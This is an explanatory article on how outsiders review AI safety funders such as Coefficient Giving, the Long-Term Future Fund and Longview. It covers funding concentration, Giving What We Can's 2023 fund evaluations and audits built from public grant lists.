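# Outside Review and Criticism of AI Safety Funders

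## Who funds AI safety, and who reviews the funders?

AI safety is the research, policy and training work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether because people misuse them or lose control of them. Private philanthropists pay for much of it. Most of the largest funders grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available. Many of their grants are speculative and go to new research groups, people changing careers, and policy organisations without a track record. Outside review means any assessment of a funder's grants or methods by people who do not work for the funder, whether or not the funder asked for it.

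### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. AI safety is one of about a dozen fields it funds. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

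Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, is the best overview of the rest. Manifund is itself a small funder. The table gives the bulletin's figures for AI safety alone.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | The foundation's stake in OpenAI |
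| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | No donor named; seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors who use its platform |
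| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | $4m | Donors of all sizes |

Longview mostly advises rich individuals, designing their giving strategies and recommending grants for them to make. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, finds most of its grantees through its own research and does not answer most unsolicited proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants for Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve evaluators, three of them anonymous. Manifund publishes every proposal and gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who make grants on their own judgement.

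The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026, made many grants but gave out relatively little money. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Many went to individuals or to projects that had never raised money before.

Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two published grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The lists are also incomplete. Manifund could not find Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever in them, the $160 million it gave in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

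### How concentrated the money is

Taken at face value, the bulletin's rows add up to about $566 million for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient. For 2026, the expected total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. Much of that fall comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient's share would be 62%. The foundation said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by November 1.

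The money also comes from fewer people than the number of funds suggests. In SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn paid for $34.10 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund that uses the same allocation method. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can apply to SFF and be judged by different people, but nearly half the money there is still Moskovitz's. Coefficient's other donors provided more than $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but that figure covers all of its fields, and global health has been a large part of its fundraising.

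Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps only 30 to 60 people in the world work in AI safety grantmaking, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them.

The staff of AI companies may soon change who funds AI safety. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued this commitment at $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) pointed out that the company's stock-market filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees' gifts look firmer. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees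 and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges, before the company's match. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the field's total expected funding for 2026.

Nobody knows whether a tenth will. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and those who put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity, face no deadline for passing it on. Forecasts for AI wealth as a whole vary widely. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects it to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought estimates of this kind might be radically too high or radically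 too low. They might be too high because even the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier waves of wealth, while the forecast assumes something like 10%. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, in which case a crash in AI companies' value would hurt the old funders as well as the new ones.

New donors would not automatically mean new decision-makers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient, Longview and Astralis among the advisers well placed to direct the employees' money. (Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots. Pollard quotes Berger as saying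 at a public discussion in late July, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." But if a few dozen donors all hire the same few advisers, control of the money will be much more concentrated than its ownership.

### Why the grants are hard to judge

Funders in this field practise hits-based giving. They back many projects that will probably fail, because a few successes could be worth more than all the rest together. The ARM Fund, which split off from the LTFF, compares itself in *Our grantmaking process* to a venture capital firm that invests in many startups and hopes to profit from a few. EA Funds warns donors to the LTFF's successor that most grants will return little or nothing. On this view, a funder should be judged by its portfolio, meaning all the grants it has made in a field, taken together.

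Spot checks work badly on a hits-based portfolio. If one grant in a hundred produces most of the value, a reviewer who draws twenty at random will miss it four times out of five, and will correctly find the sample unimpressive. A high failure rate is also little help in judging a funder's skill, since skilled and careless hits-based funders would both have one.

Results also come late and seldom settle whether a grant was a good one. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes one of the field's better success stories. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, and Coefficient then gave Resolution $160 million. That took about three years, which is quick. But the evidence that the first grant succeeded is largely that a bigger funder later liked the result, so it would be much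 weaker if Coefficient has misjudged Resolution.

The effects of AI safety grants are harder to measure than those of global health grants. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria rates in places with and without the nets. The catastrophe that AI safety grants aim to prevent has not happened, and another year without it could mean either that the field is doing its job or that the danger was never large. Reviewers therefore rely on papers published, careers started, organisations founded and money raised later, all of which a funder can increase without making anyone safer. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* cites the difficulty of measuring impact as one reason for donors to rely on specialised grantmakers. That may be sound advice, but donors who follow it depend on the grantmakers' judgement, which is what they would most like to check.

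### What a grant changes

A funder may deserve only part of the credit for a project that plainly succeeds. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. It depends on fungibility, the extent to which one funder's grant replaces money that another would have given.

Suppose an institute can train ten researchers for $1 million, and funder A pays the whole sum. If A had refused, funder B would have given $600,000 and the institute would have trained six. A's grant is then 60% fungible, and its counterfactual impact at the institute is four researchers, although A's annual report may well list all ten.

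B still has its $600,000. Suppose B spends it on a less efficient programme that trains three researchers at $200,000 each. The world then has thirteen new researchers, compared with six if A had not made its grant, so the full counterfactual impact of A's $1 million is seven researchers. A reviewer can count the ten trained at the institute, but the six and the three rest on a guess about what B would have done, and B may not know either.

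Grantees often have several funders at once. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences among the principal supporters. Lightcone Commons is designed so that one funder's money can replace another's. When several funders want to support the same project, they divide its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, as *Closing the LTFF* explains. If one drops out, the others may just pay more.

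### Five kinds of outside review

Outsiders have tried to get past these difficulties in five main ways.

In an evaluation with access to files, the funder lets a reviewer read internal material, such as grant write-ups and rejected applications, and question its staff. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluates funds so that it can recommend them to donors. It assessed the LTFF for this purpose in 2023.

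A reviewer can audit a funder without its permission by using published grant lists, tax filings and grantees' own announcements. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outsider looked through the websites of 89 organisations that SFF had recommended for funding, sorted them by cause, and found that 86% of the money went to AI. Larger audits have become easier since August 2026, when Manifund opened Trace, a database that by November covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who do not report their giving are guesses.

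In a prize contest, a sponsor offers money for the best criticism and appoints the judges. These contests often invite red-teaming, which means looking for the strongest case against a plan, belief or organisation. The sponsor may be the funder under criticism or someone close to it.

Some complaints come from applicants whom a funder rejected or kept waiting. They know first-hand how the funder treated them, but rarely see the competing proposals. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly made a similar complaint. Transformer quotes her as saying that Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

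In a hostile investigation, the investigators start from the belief that the funder is doing harm. They may be political opponents, industry groups or journalists, and they may use leaks, public records or, if they are legislators, the power to demand documents. They want to persuade voters or officials, and have no particular interest in helping the funder choose better grants.

A commissioned review, one that the funder asked for or paid for, can take more than one of these forms. The label on a review therefore says little about how free the reviewer was. Five questions get closer to that:

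- Who pays? Payment includes general support as well as a fee for the particular review. Coefficient's money keeps Transformer running whether or not the outlet writes about Coefficient.
- Who sets the scope? A reviewer whom the funder asks about the speed of its decisions may never reach the question of whether it backs the right projects.
- Who controls access? Funders can decline, or say that they are not ready. Giving What We Can approached eight possible subjects for evaluation in 2026 and found one available and ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).
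- Who decides on publication? If the funder can hold back or edit a report, readers will see a selection of the reviews that took place.
- Who may employ the reviewer next? This includes future grants as well as jobs. The people best able to judge an alignment research grant mostly work in the field, where in 2025 one funder supplied about seven dollars in every ten.

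## What did evaluators find when funders opened their files?

The main review of this kind took place in 2023, when Giving What We Can (GWWC) evaluated the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Both funds took donations of any size from the public and supported work on AI risk, and Longview's also covered pandemics and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy reports that its fund's largest item in 2024 was $733,000 for six European groups working on the EU's AI Act. GWWC decided to recommend both funds and to pass them money from its own new Risks and Resilience Fund.

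In their entire history, the two funds together gave away less than a tenth as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Ordinary donors could not give to Coefficient, and GWWC did not evaluate it.

### How GWWC went about it

Until 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC) chose which funds to recommend using rough signs such as their reputation among similar organisations. It then set out to evaluate six grantmakers and charity evaluators, two each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The research team explained in Giving What We Can's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with readers, that it chose the LTFF mainly because GWWC's donors gave more to it than to other funds in the field. GWWC chose Longview partly because six of the 16 fundraising organisations it surveyed named Longview as an evaluator they would consider relying on after a good review, which meant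 that a good review could influence donations beyond GWWC's own.

According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, its researchers started from a general list of questions and used it to request documents. They then worked out which questions would decide the outcome, showed these to the organisation under review, and sometimes changed them in response. As they investigated, they shared their thinking so that the organisation could correct them or supply more information.

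The researchers spent about ten person-days on each organisation, much of it on planning, internal discussion and correspondence.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) gives the fullest account of what evaluators saw. Longview showed them almost the whole case for several of the fund's grants. For the others, they saw what Longview had told its donors, which generally left out some of the considerations its staff had weighed. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or grant investigations, its questionnaires for grantees, its internal grantmaking guide and an annotated list of its advisers. Longview had removed sensitive details from some of these files.

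Neither Townsend nor Sjir Hoeijmakers, the colleague who worked most closely on the report, had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Three outsiders commented on a draft, two from Founders Pledge and one from Effective Giving, both of which also advise donors. Founders Pledge ran a competing fund that GWWC had not yet evaluated. Townsend wrote that GWWC should bring in experts earlier next time. An expert who first sees the report as a draft can question its reasoning but has little chance to request other files.

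GWWC reported much the same limits for the LTFF: conflicts of interest, restricted access, little expertise of its own and little outside help.

### What the reviewers found at Longview

Townsend formed a high opinion of Longview's grantmaking. Its staff drew on a surprisingly wide network to find projects and consulted specialists on technical proposals. They usually wrote down the case against a grant and explained why they thought the case for it was stronger. They also ranked the available grants against one another.

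Townsend described two grants in detail without naming the recipients. The first came from the Emerging Challenges Fund, after another funder had referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, who were among the best-qualified people Townsend could think of, and made some of the money conditional on the first year's results. The reviewers found no significant gaps in the reasoning. But the project was in a technical area they did not know, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

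The second grant, made several years earlier from other funds, went to an organisation the reviewers knew. Longview had forecast how the grantee would do on several measures but had not comprehensively checked the forecasts afterwards. The reviewers checked them using public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded Longview's expectations. This is some of the best evidence in the evaluation because it compares a prediction with a result, but it covers only one grant, to an organisation that had already had some success. The reviewers also noticed that Longview had written nothing negative about the track records of the people involved.

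The grant investigations varied in depth. Only some included forecasts, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Longview generally shared more reasoning for larger grants, which Townsend thought reasonable. Longview told the reviewers that it checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. This weakness matters because a funder is less likely to renew grants that went badly, which are the ones whose forecasts it most needs to check.

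Longview had neither a standard measure of a grant's benefits nor a fixed threshold for funding, while the LTFF scored its applications. Townsend accepted Longview's argument that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a threshold up to date would take time away from finding and assessing grants.

Two gaps in the evidence are important. The reviewers saw only one case in which Longview thoroughly considered a grant and then did not fund it, so they learned little about how well it chose which projects to reject. They also checked no detailed examples of Longview's coordination with other funders, though they saw references to it sharing its reasoning and agreeing on grant sizes with them. This coordination matters because the Emerging Challenges Fund had told donors that many of its grants would be highly fungible, so the value of a donation depended largely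 on what other funders did with the money it freed.

### What they found at the LTFF

GWWC judged that the LTFF attracted strong applicants, had a sound basic process for choosing among them and could make good use of more money. But the fund recorded too little of its reasoning, and what it did record needed to be better and more varied. It was also slow to answer applicants. GWWC blamed both problems mainly on a rise in applications that the fund could not keep up with.

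| | Emerging Challenges Fund | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipient | Larger organisations | Individuals and small or new projects |
| Share of grants on AI risk | Lower | Higher |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Would someone else have paid? | More often | Less often |
| Main faults | Uneven depth; one-sided public reports | Thin records of reasoning; slow replies |

Townsend thought that the LTFF had more room to improve its processes, but did not infer that Longview's grants did more good per dollar. That caution was right, because a fund that makes a few large grants can write more about each, and a reviewer who reads files will tend to prefer the fund with better files. The LTFF's grants could have been more valuable if they went to people nobody else would have funded. GWWC concluded that it had no justifiable way to rank the two funds.

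### From "no clearly better alternative" to a recommendation

GWWC recommended both funds partly because it knew of no clearly better way to give money to reduce catastrophic risks. But it had only compared the two funds with each other. It had not evaluated the Founders Pledge fund. The only other funder it knew of that ordinary donors could support was Manifund, which it set aside as a platform rather than an expert evaluator.

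This test is also easier to pass when the reviewer knows less. A reviewer with a week and incomplete files will rarely find clear differences between two funds, and if the reviewer finds none, both funds pass.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) had at first described a much stricter standard, under which an evaluator had to reliably recommend or fund the most cost-effective opportunities, given some plausible set of values and beliefs. The outside readers objected that no evaluator could meet it. GWWC replied that it had meant only that it had evaluated no clearly better option, and it changed the wording. In the question-and-answer session, GWWC added that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if its work was not especially impressive. For example, a field's only evaluator might qualify by doing a good enough job.

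Under this standard, GWWC could still turn down a funder when it had a better one for comparison. In animal welfare, it declined to recommend Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme because EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund did slightly better on several indicators. It said it might have recommended the programme if the other fund had not existed.

The rule makes sense for a donor who has already decided to give through a fund in this field, because that donor has to choose something and GWWC had found positive evidence about how both funds worked. But a donor still choosing between AI safety and malaria nets learns much less from it, because GWWC did not try to show that either fund did more good than a given alternative in another field.

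Because GWWC could not rank the funds, it decided to split its own fund's money equally between them. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good at one fund and two at the other, but nobody knows which fund is better. An equal split yields 1.5 units per dollar. Choosing one fund at random yields the same on average, with more risk. If GWWC knew which fund was better, it could give all the money to that fund and get two units per dollar, a third more.

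Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists payments totaling just over $1 million for each fund by July 2026. In the example above, a correct ranking would have been worth about as much as another $700,000 in donations. GWWC could not have known in 2023 how much it would raise, and more time might not have settled the ranking. Even so, twenty researcher-days was little time to spend on a ranking that could have been worth that much.

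GWWC kept exactly to the equal split, giving each fund $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03 between October 2024 and July 2026. Townsend had written that GWWC might reconsider if its money became a large part of either fund's grantmaking, and by 2025 it was a major source of money for both. That year GWWC sent the LTFF about $650,000, while the LTFF gave out about $1.2 million. Most of GWWC's money arrived in December, partly because EA Funds' merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA movement, had delayed earlier payments. GWWC sent Longview's fund almost as much. That fund's contributions for the year totaled $1.5 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025).

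### GWWC's ties to the funds

GWWC had helped create one of the funds it was judging. In 2022 it started the Longtermism Fund, later renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund, and asked Longview to choose the grants. GWWC wrote the launch announcement and the public reports. The first report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), announced four grants totaling $175,000, the largest to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Townsend, the evaluation's main author, had answered a reader's comment on the launch announcement while GWWC was speaking for the fund.

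GWWC, Longview and EA Funds also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. About a year before the evaluations appeared, *Bad omens in current EA governance* complained that Effective Ventures, through GWWC, was recommending funds it ran itself and had not disclosed the conflict. The post's author withdrew the claim about disclosure after GWWC pointed to a notice elsewhere on its website, but still wanted the notice to be more prominent. GWWC replied that it raised its own money, set its own strategy and gained nothing by recommending other parts of Effective Ventures. But the projects answered to the same board of trustees.

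Townsend disclosed these ties near the start of the report. GWWC also gave up managing the fund's communications to reach "a more impartial decision", according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund*, but not until partway through the evaluation. At first it had not settled whether it was reviewing the fund, Longview's grantmaking or Longview as a whole, partly because it was still deciding the fund's future. Townsend said it was a mistake not to clarify this sooner. The legal tie was also about to loosen. In November 2023, the month GWWC published its results, the trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity decided to make all its projects independent organisations over the next one to two years, according to EV UK (2023).

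It is hard to tell how much these ties affected the result. GWWC's harshest criticism of the fund concerned its own work. The reviewers found that Longview's internal files almost always discussed a grant's possible downsides, while the public reports that GWWC had written left them out. A reviewer trying to protect the fund could easily have omitted this finding. The conflict may have influenced the criteria more. GWWC said it recommended the fund partly because the fund's scope and structure suited the Risks and Resilience Fund, which was to be a default choice for donors with varied values. GWWC had created the Emerging Challenges Fund to fill nearly the same role. Townsend admitted this conflict but still counted the match in the fund's favour.

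### What donors and commenters objected to

One commenter on Giving What We Can's announcement had expected the project to be "a rubber stamp on the EA ecosystem", but changed their mind after reading the results. GWWC had declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations. It had also stopped evaluating the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that focuses on wellbeing, because finishing the evaluation did not seem worthwhile. Both decisions were outside the field of catastrophic risks, where GWWC approved everything it looked at.

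Another commenter objected that GWWC's animal welfare fund split its money equally between EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund and a single charity. He argued that if GWWC trusted the Animal Welfare Fund's judgement, it should let that fund manage all the money, since it could then support the charity whenever it thought that was the best option. GWWC replied that it thought the Animal Welfare Fund could use more money well, but did not defer to it on everything. GWWC had found faults in the fund's work and could not show that either option was better. The same reasoning applies at least as well to the LTFF and Longview, which supported different kinds of project.

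The same commenter suspected GWWC of favouring whatever was easiest to measure. GWWC conceded that its recommendations contained "some implicit measurability bias". It had chosen that charity because more evidence about it was already public, though others might have been just as good.

A third objection, more directly about AI safety, came in 2024 from a donor who complained that GWWC's habit of recommending its catastrophic risk funds alongside GiveWell had given the impression that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell. The donor then read the reports and found the case for the LTFF much less certain. The reports' main author, who had since left GWWC, replied that people who take AI risk very seriously would probably want to give to the LTFF even if its evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. He also worried that warning labels might make the funds look worse than they were.

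His reply explains why a well-informed donor might accept weaker evidence, but it does little for donors who do not know the evidence is weaker. Giving What We Can (GWWC) says in its account of its methods that the quality of its recommendations varies between fields, but it is less careful in its advertising. GWWC's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* tells donors that its researchers have "vetted the best giving options in this area". For the 2023 report, people without deep expertise in the field reviewed two funds, and the report's author called it a "minimum-viable-product attempt".

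### Both funds close

Giving What We Can (GWWC) did not evaluate the LTFF or the Emerging Challenges Fund again before they closed, although it had named both among its next priorities. Its 2025 round covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. The catastrophic risk funds therefore missed out on the kind of follow-up GiveWell received. GWWC had asked GiveWell for three improvements in 2023, and found progress on all of them. It also reran the Happier Lives Institute's older estimate for a malaria charity using the institute's newer assumptions, and the charity then looked roughly as good as the ones the institute preferred. GWWC could not have run such a test on Longview, which had no standard measure of how much good a grant did.

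Longview announced in 2026 that it was closing the Emerging Challenges Fund after a final round of grants. More than 2,000 donors had contributed to the fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. It directs the fund's supporters to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview says it has not evaluated in depth. GWWC had recommended the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview mentions that the Risks and Resilience Fund has allocated money to it in the past.

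The LTFF's managers gave different reasons for closing theirs. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do, and that other funders now made many of the kinds of grant the LTFF had specialised in. Some of the grants he was keenest on also created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. The managers decided not to hand over the fund's name because they thought its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

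If they are right, evaluating such a fund largely means evaluating its staff, and the evaluation goes out of date when those staff leave, because a new team could copy the process without having the same judgement. The 2023 review had concentrated instead on applicants, processes and written reasoning.

The closure also casts some doubt on the LTFF's "significant room for funding", one of GWWC's reasons for recommending it. The managers planned to give about a quarter of the remaining money to the LTFF's successor, as a seed grant that EA Funds puts at about $1 million. That means the LTFF had around $4 million left, more than three times what it gave out in 2025. A balance in 2026 does not prove the fund lacked good uses for money in 2023, and some of it may have arrived recently. But GWWC itself had found that the LTFF struggled to process applications, and extra donations do not fix that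 unless the fund spends them on staff.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026 with a new full-time head. It mainly funds early-stage AI projects, usually with grants below $150,000. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can (GWWC) tells donors that the favourable 2023 conclusion does not apply to the new fund, because the team is new and the remit slightly different. GWWC lists the fund on its donation platform without recommending it, but counts the seed grant as a positive sign because the LTFF's managers could have spent the money themselves.

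Some GWWC donors will probably end up supporting the new Transformative AI Fund, even though GWWC has not evaluated it. GWWC sent the LTFF about $130,000 in June and July 2026, shortly before the closure, and promised it a share of donations received up to the end of September. The LTFF's managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest will go to the Transformative AI Fund.

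### A new round with one participant

Giving What We Can (GWWC) wanted to replace its lost recommendations with several new evaluations in 2026. It approached eight funders, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. GWWC began evaluating that fund and aimed to have results by December. It did not name the other seven or give their individual reasons. Some may have had good reasons, since a fund that opened in August, for instance, had almost no grants to review. GWWC did not open the files of any fund devoted to AI safety in 2026.

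GWWC plans a larger round of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, which should have a track record by then. GWWC is considering other candidates, but they have not yet confirmed. Until it has the new results, GWWC will hold back at least part of the money the Risks and Resilience Fund has received since October. The nuclear fund may get a share, but GWWC does not expect to give it everything, because it wants to serve donors with a wider range of priorities.

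This policy is stricter than the one GWWC followed in 2023. GWWC is prepared to keep donors waiting for months rather than send their money to funds it has not examined. It says it may find no fund worth relying on in the 2027 round, in which case its researchers expect to choose the grants themselves after consulting experts. GWWC would then need someone to evaluate its own grants, a considerable change of role for an organization that began evaluating grantmakers because it lacked the capacity to assess individual charities.

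### Reviews that funders order themselves

A funder can hire outsiders to assess its grants, or ask its grantees and rejected applicants how it treats them, without waiting for GWWC. AI safety funders appear to have published very little of either kind of feedback.

Both practices exist elsewhere in philanthropy. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation routinely hires consultants to evaluate the work it funds, according to a member of its evaluation staff writing in American University's *Evaluating Evaluators*. A foundation officer selects the consultants and helps design the evaluations, so the foundation keeps considerable control over what the consultants examine, but they can spend far more time on the work than GWWC's two researchers had.

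GiveWell has used a cheaper method, surveying organisations it funded and four that reached a late stage of investigation without receiving a grant. Two of the four replied, which GiveWell acknowledged was too few to support strong conclusions. It planned to repeat the survey in 2026 to follow trends and look for differences by grant size and research area.

A survey of this sort would have suited the LTFF. It had far more applicants than GiveWell, and one of the two main faults GWWC found was slow replies, which applicants could have described better than anyone. EA Funds says that quick and reliable answers are now one of its top priorities. It has also promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, written by the fund's own staff, with the first due before the end of 2026.

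## What can an outsider learn from public grant records alone?

Most outside reviewers have not seen the kind of files that GWWC saw. Funders publish lists of many of their grants, usually with the recipient, the amount, the date and a sentence or two about the purpose. Four audits published between 2021 and 2024 relied on such lists, two for the LTFF and two for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

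### How the LTFF's early grantees did

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) looks into 28 grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. By then the grantees had been given at least two years to produce something. The fund had also begun to publish its reasons at some length, so Sempere could compare the results with what the fund had hoped for.

He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two forums where much of the field's writing appears, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. When a commenter asked whose expectations he meant, he said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

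| Outcome | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All grants in the table | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

The table omits five grants, worth $195,000, for which he thought he might have a conflict of interest. He did not want to use things people had told him before they knew he might evaluate them.

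Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but in his own table 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. The gaps in the data matter more. Counting the five omitted grants, he reached no verdict on 11 of the 28, and those 11 grants received 48% of the money. The success rate across all 28 could be anywhere from 39%, if all 11 failed, to 79%, if they all succeeded.

The grants he could find little about were also larger, averaging $48,000 compared with $30,000 for those he could judge. He was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

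Even an exact success rate would have been hard to interpret. Sempere found his figure intuitively disappointing, but allowed that it might reflect the right amount of risk. A commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Sempere replied that a low success rate is encouraging only if the most valuable projects are also the most likely to fail outright, as with lottery tickets. He expected a good organisation to show partial successes along the way, so repeated failures would lower his opinion of it.

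The table also has no category for runaway successes, which is a serious omission for a hits-based fund. Another commenter pointed out that one grant could have produced 99% of the total value, and that it could even be one of the grants that fell short of hopes.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Miles had other income, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but admitted that its value depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he could not measure. The other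 assessment, of a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, relied mainly on the organiser's account.

He showed the full grant-by-grant version to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He kept it private because he thought that most grantees had taken worthwhile risks and that a bad public review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. This was considerate, and many of the grantees were private individuals, but readers cannot check 15 of his 17 verdicts. Someone who had read the private version said it contained few surprises and that regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of it. If so, donors outside that circle had the most to learn from it, but they never saw it.

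Sempere did notice that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than the others, a pattern that a funder could use. He added in the comments that grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered. Researchers with vague plans did worse, though he suspected he might be calling the plans vague because the researchers had failed.

### What Open Philanthropy's technical grants paid for

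In October 2024, an outsider spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants by research topic, mostly from their titles alone. The grants listed for 2024 came to $28 million. Of this, 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The outsider concluded that very few grants were directly aimed at making AI systems safe.

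On these figures, evaluations received about $19 million and all other technical work about $9 million. If that $9 million followed an 80% fall from 2022, the other work received about $45 million that year.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the year had two months left and that the website did not yet include every approved grant. The employee called $28 million a "modest underestimate". In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving put its technical AI safety giving for 2024 at $46 million. If the two figures cover the same kinds of grant, the audit captured only 61% of the year's total, and its conclusions depend on where the other $18 million went.

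| Use of the missing $18m | Evaluations' share of 2024 | Fall in other work since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All on evaluations | 80% | 80% |
| Split like the listed grants | 68% | 67% |
| All on other work | 41% | 40% |

Other work fell in all three cases, but possibly by only half as much as the audit reported.

Accounting for multi-year grants could shrink the fall further, because Open Philanthropy generally records the full amount in the year it makes the grant. Suppose $15 million of the $45 million for 2022 was support for three years. Spreading it evenly would lower the 2022 figure to $35 million and raise the 2024 figure from $9 million to $14 million. The fall would then be 60%, even without counting any late-posted grants.

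Some of the results also depend on how the auditor classified a few large grants. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford about $5.4 million over four years for a programme in "technical AI governance", which could reasonably count as either technical work or policy. That grant equals 60% of the $9 million the auditor found for everything except evaluations.

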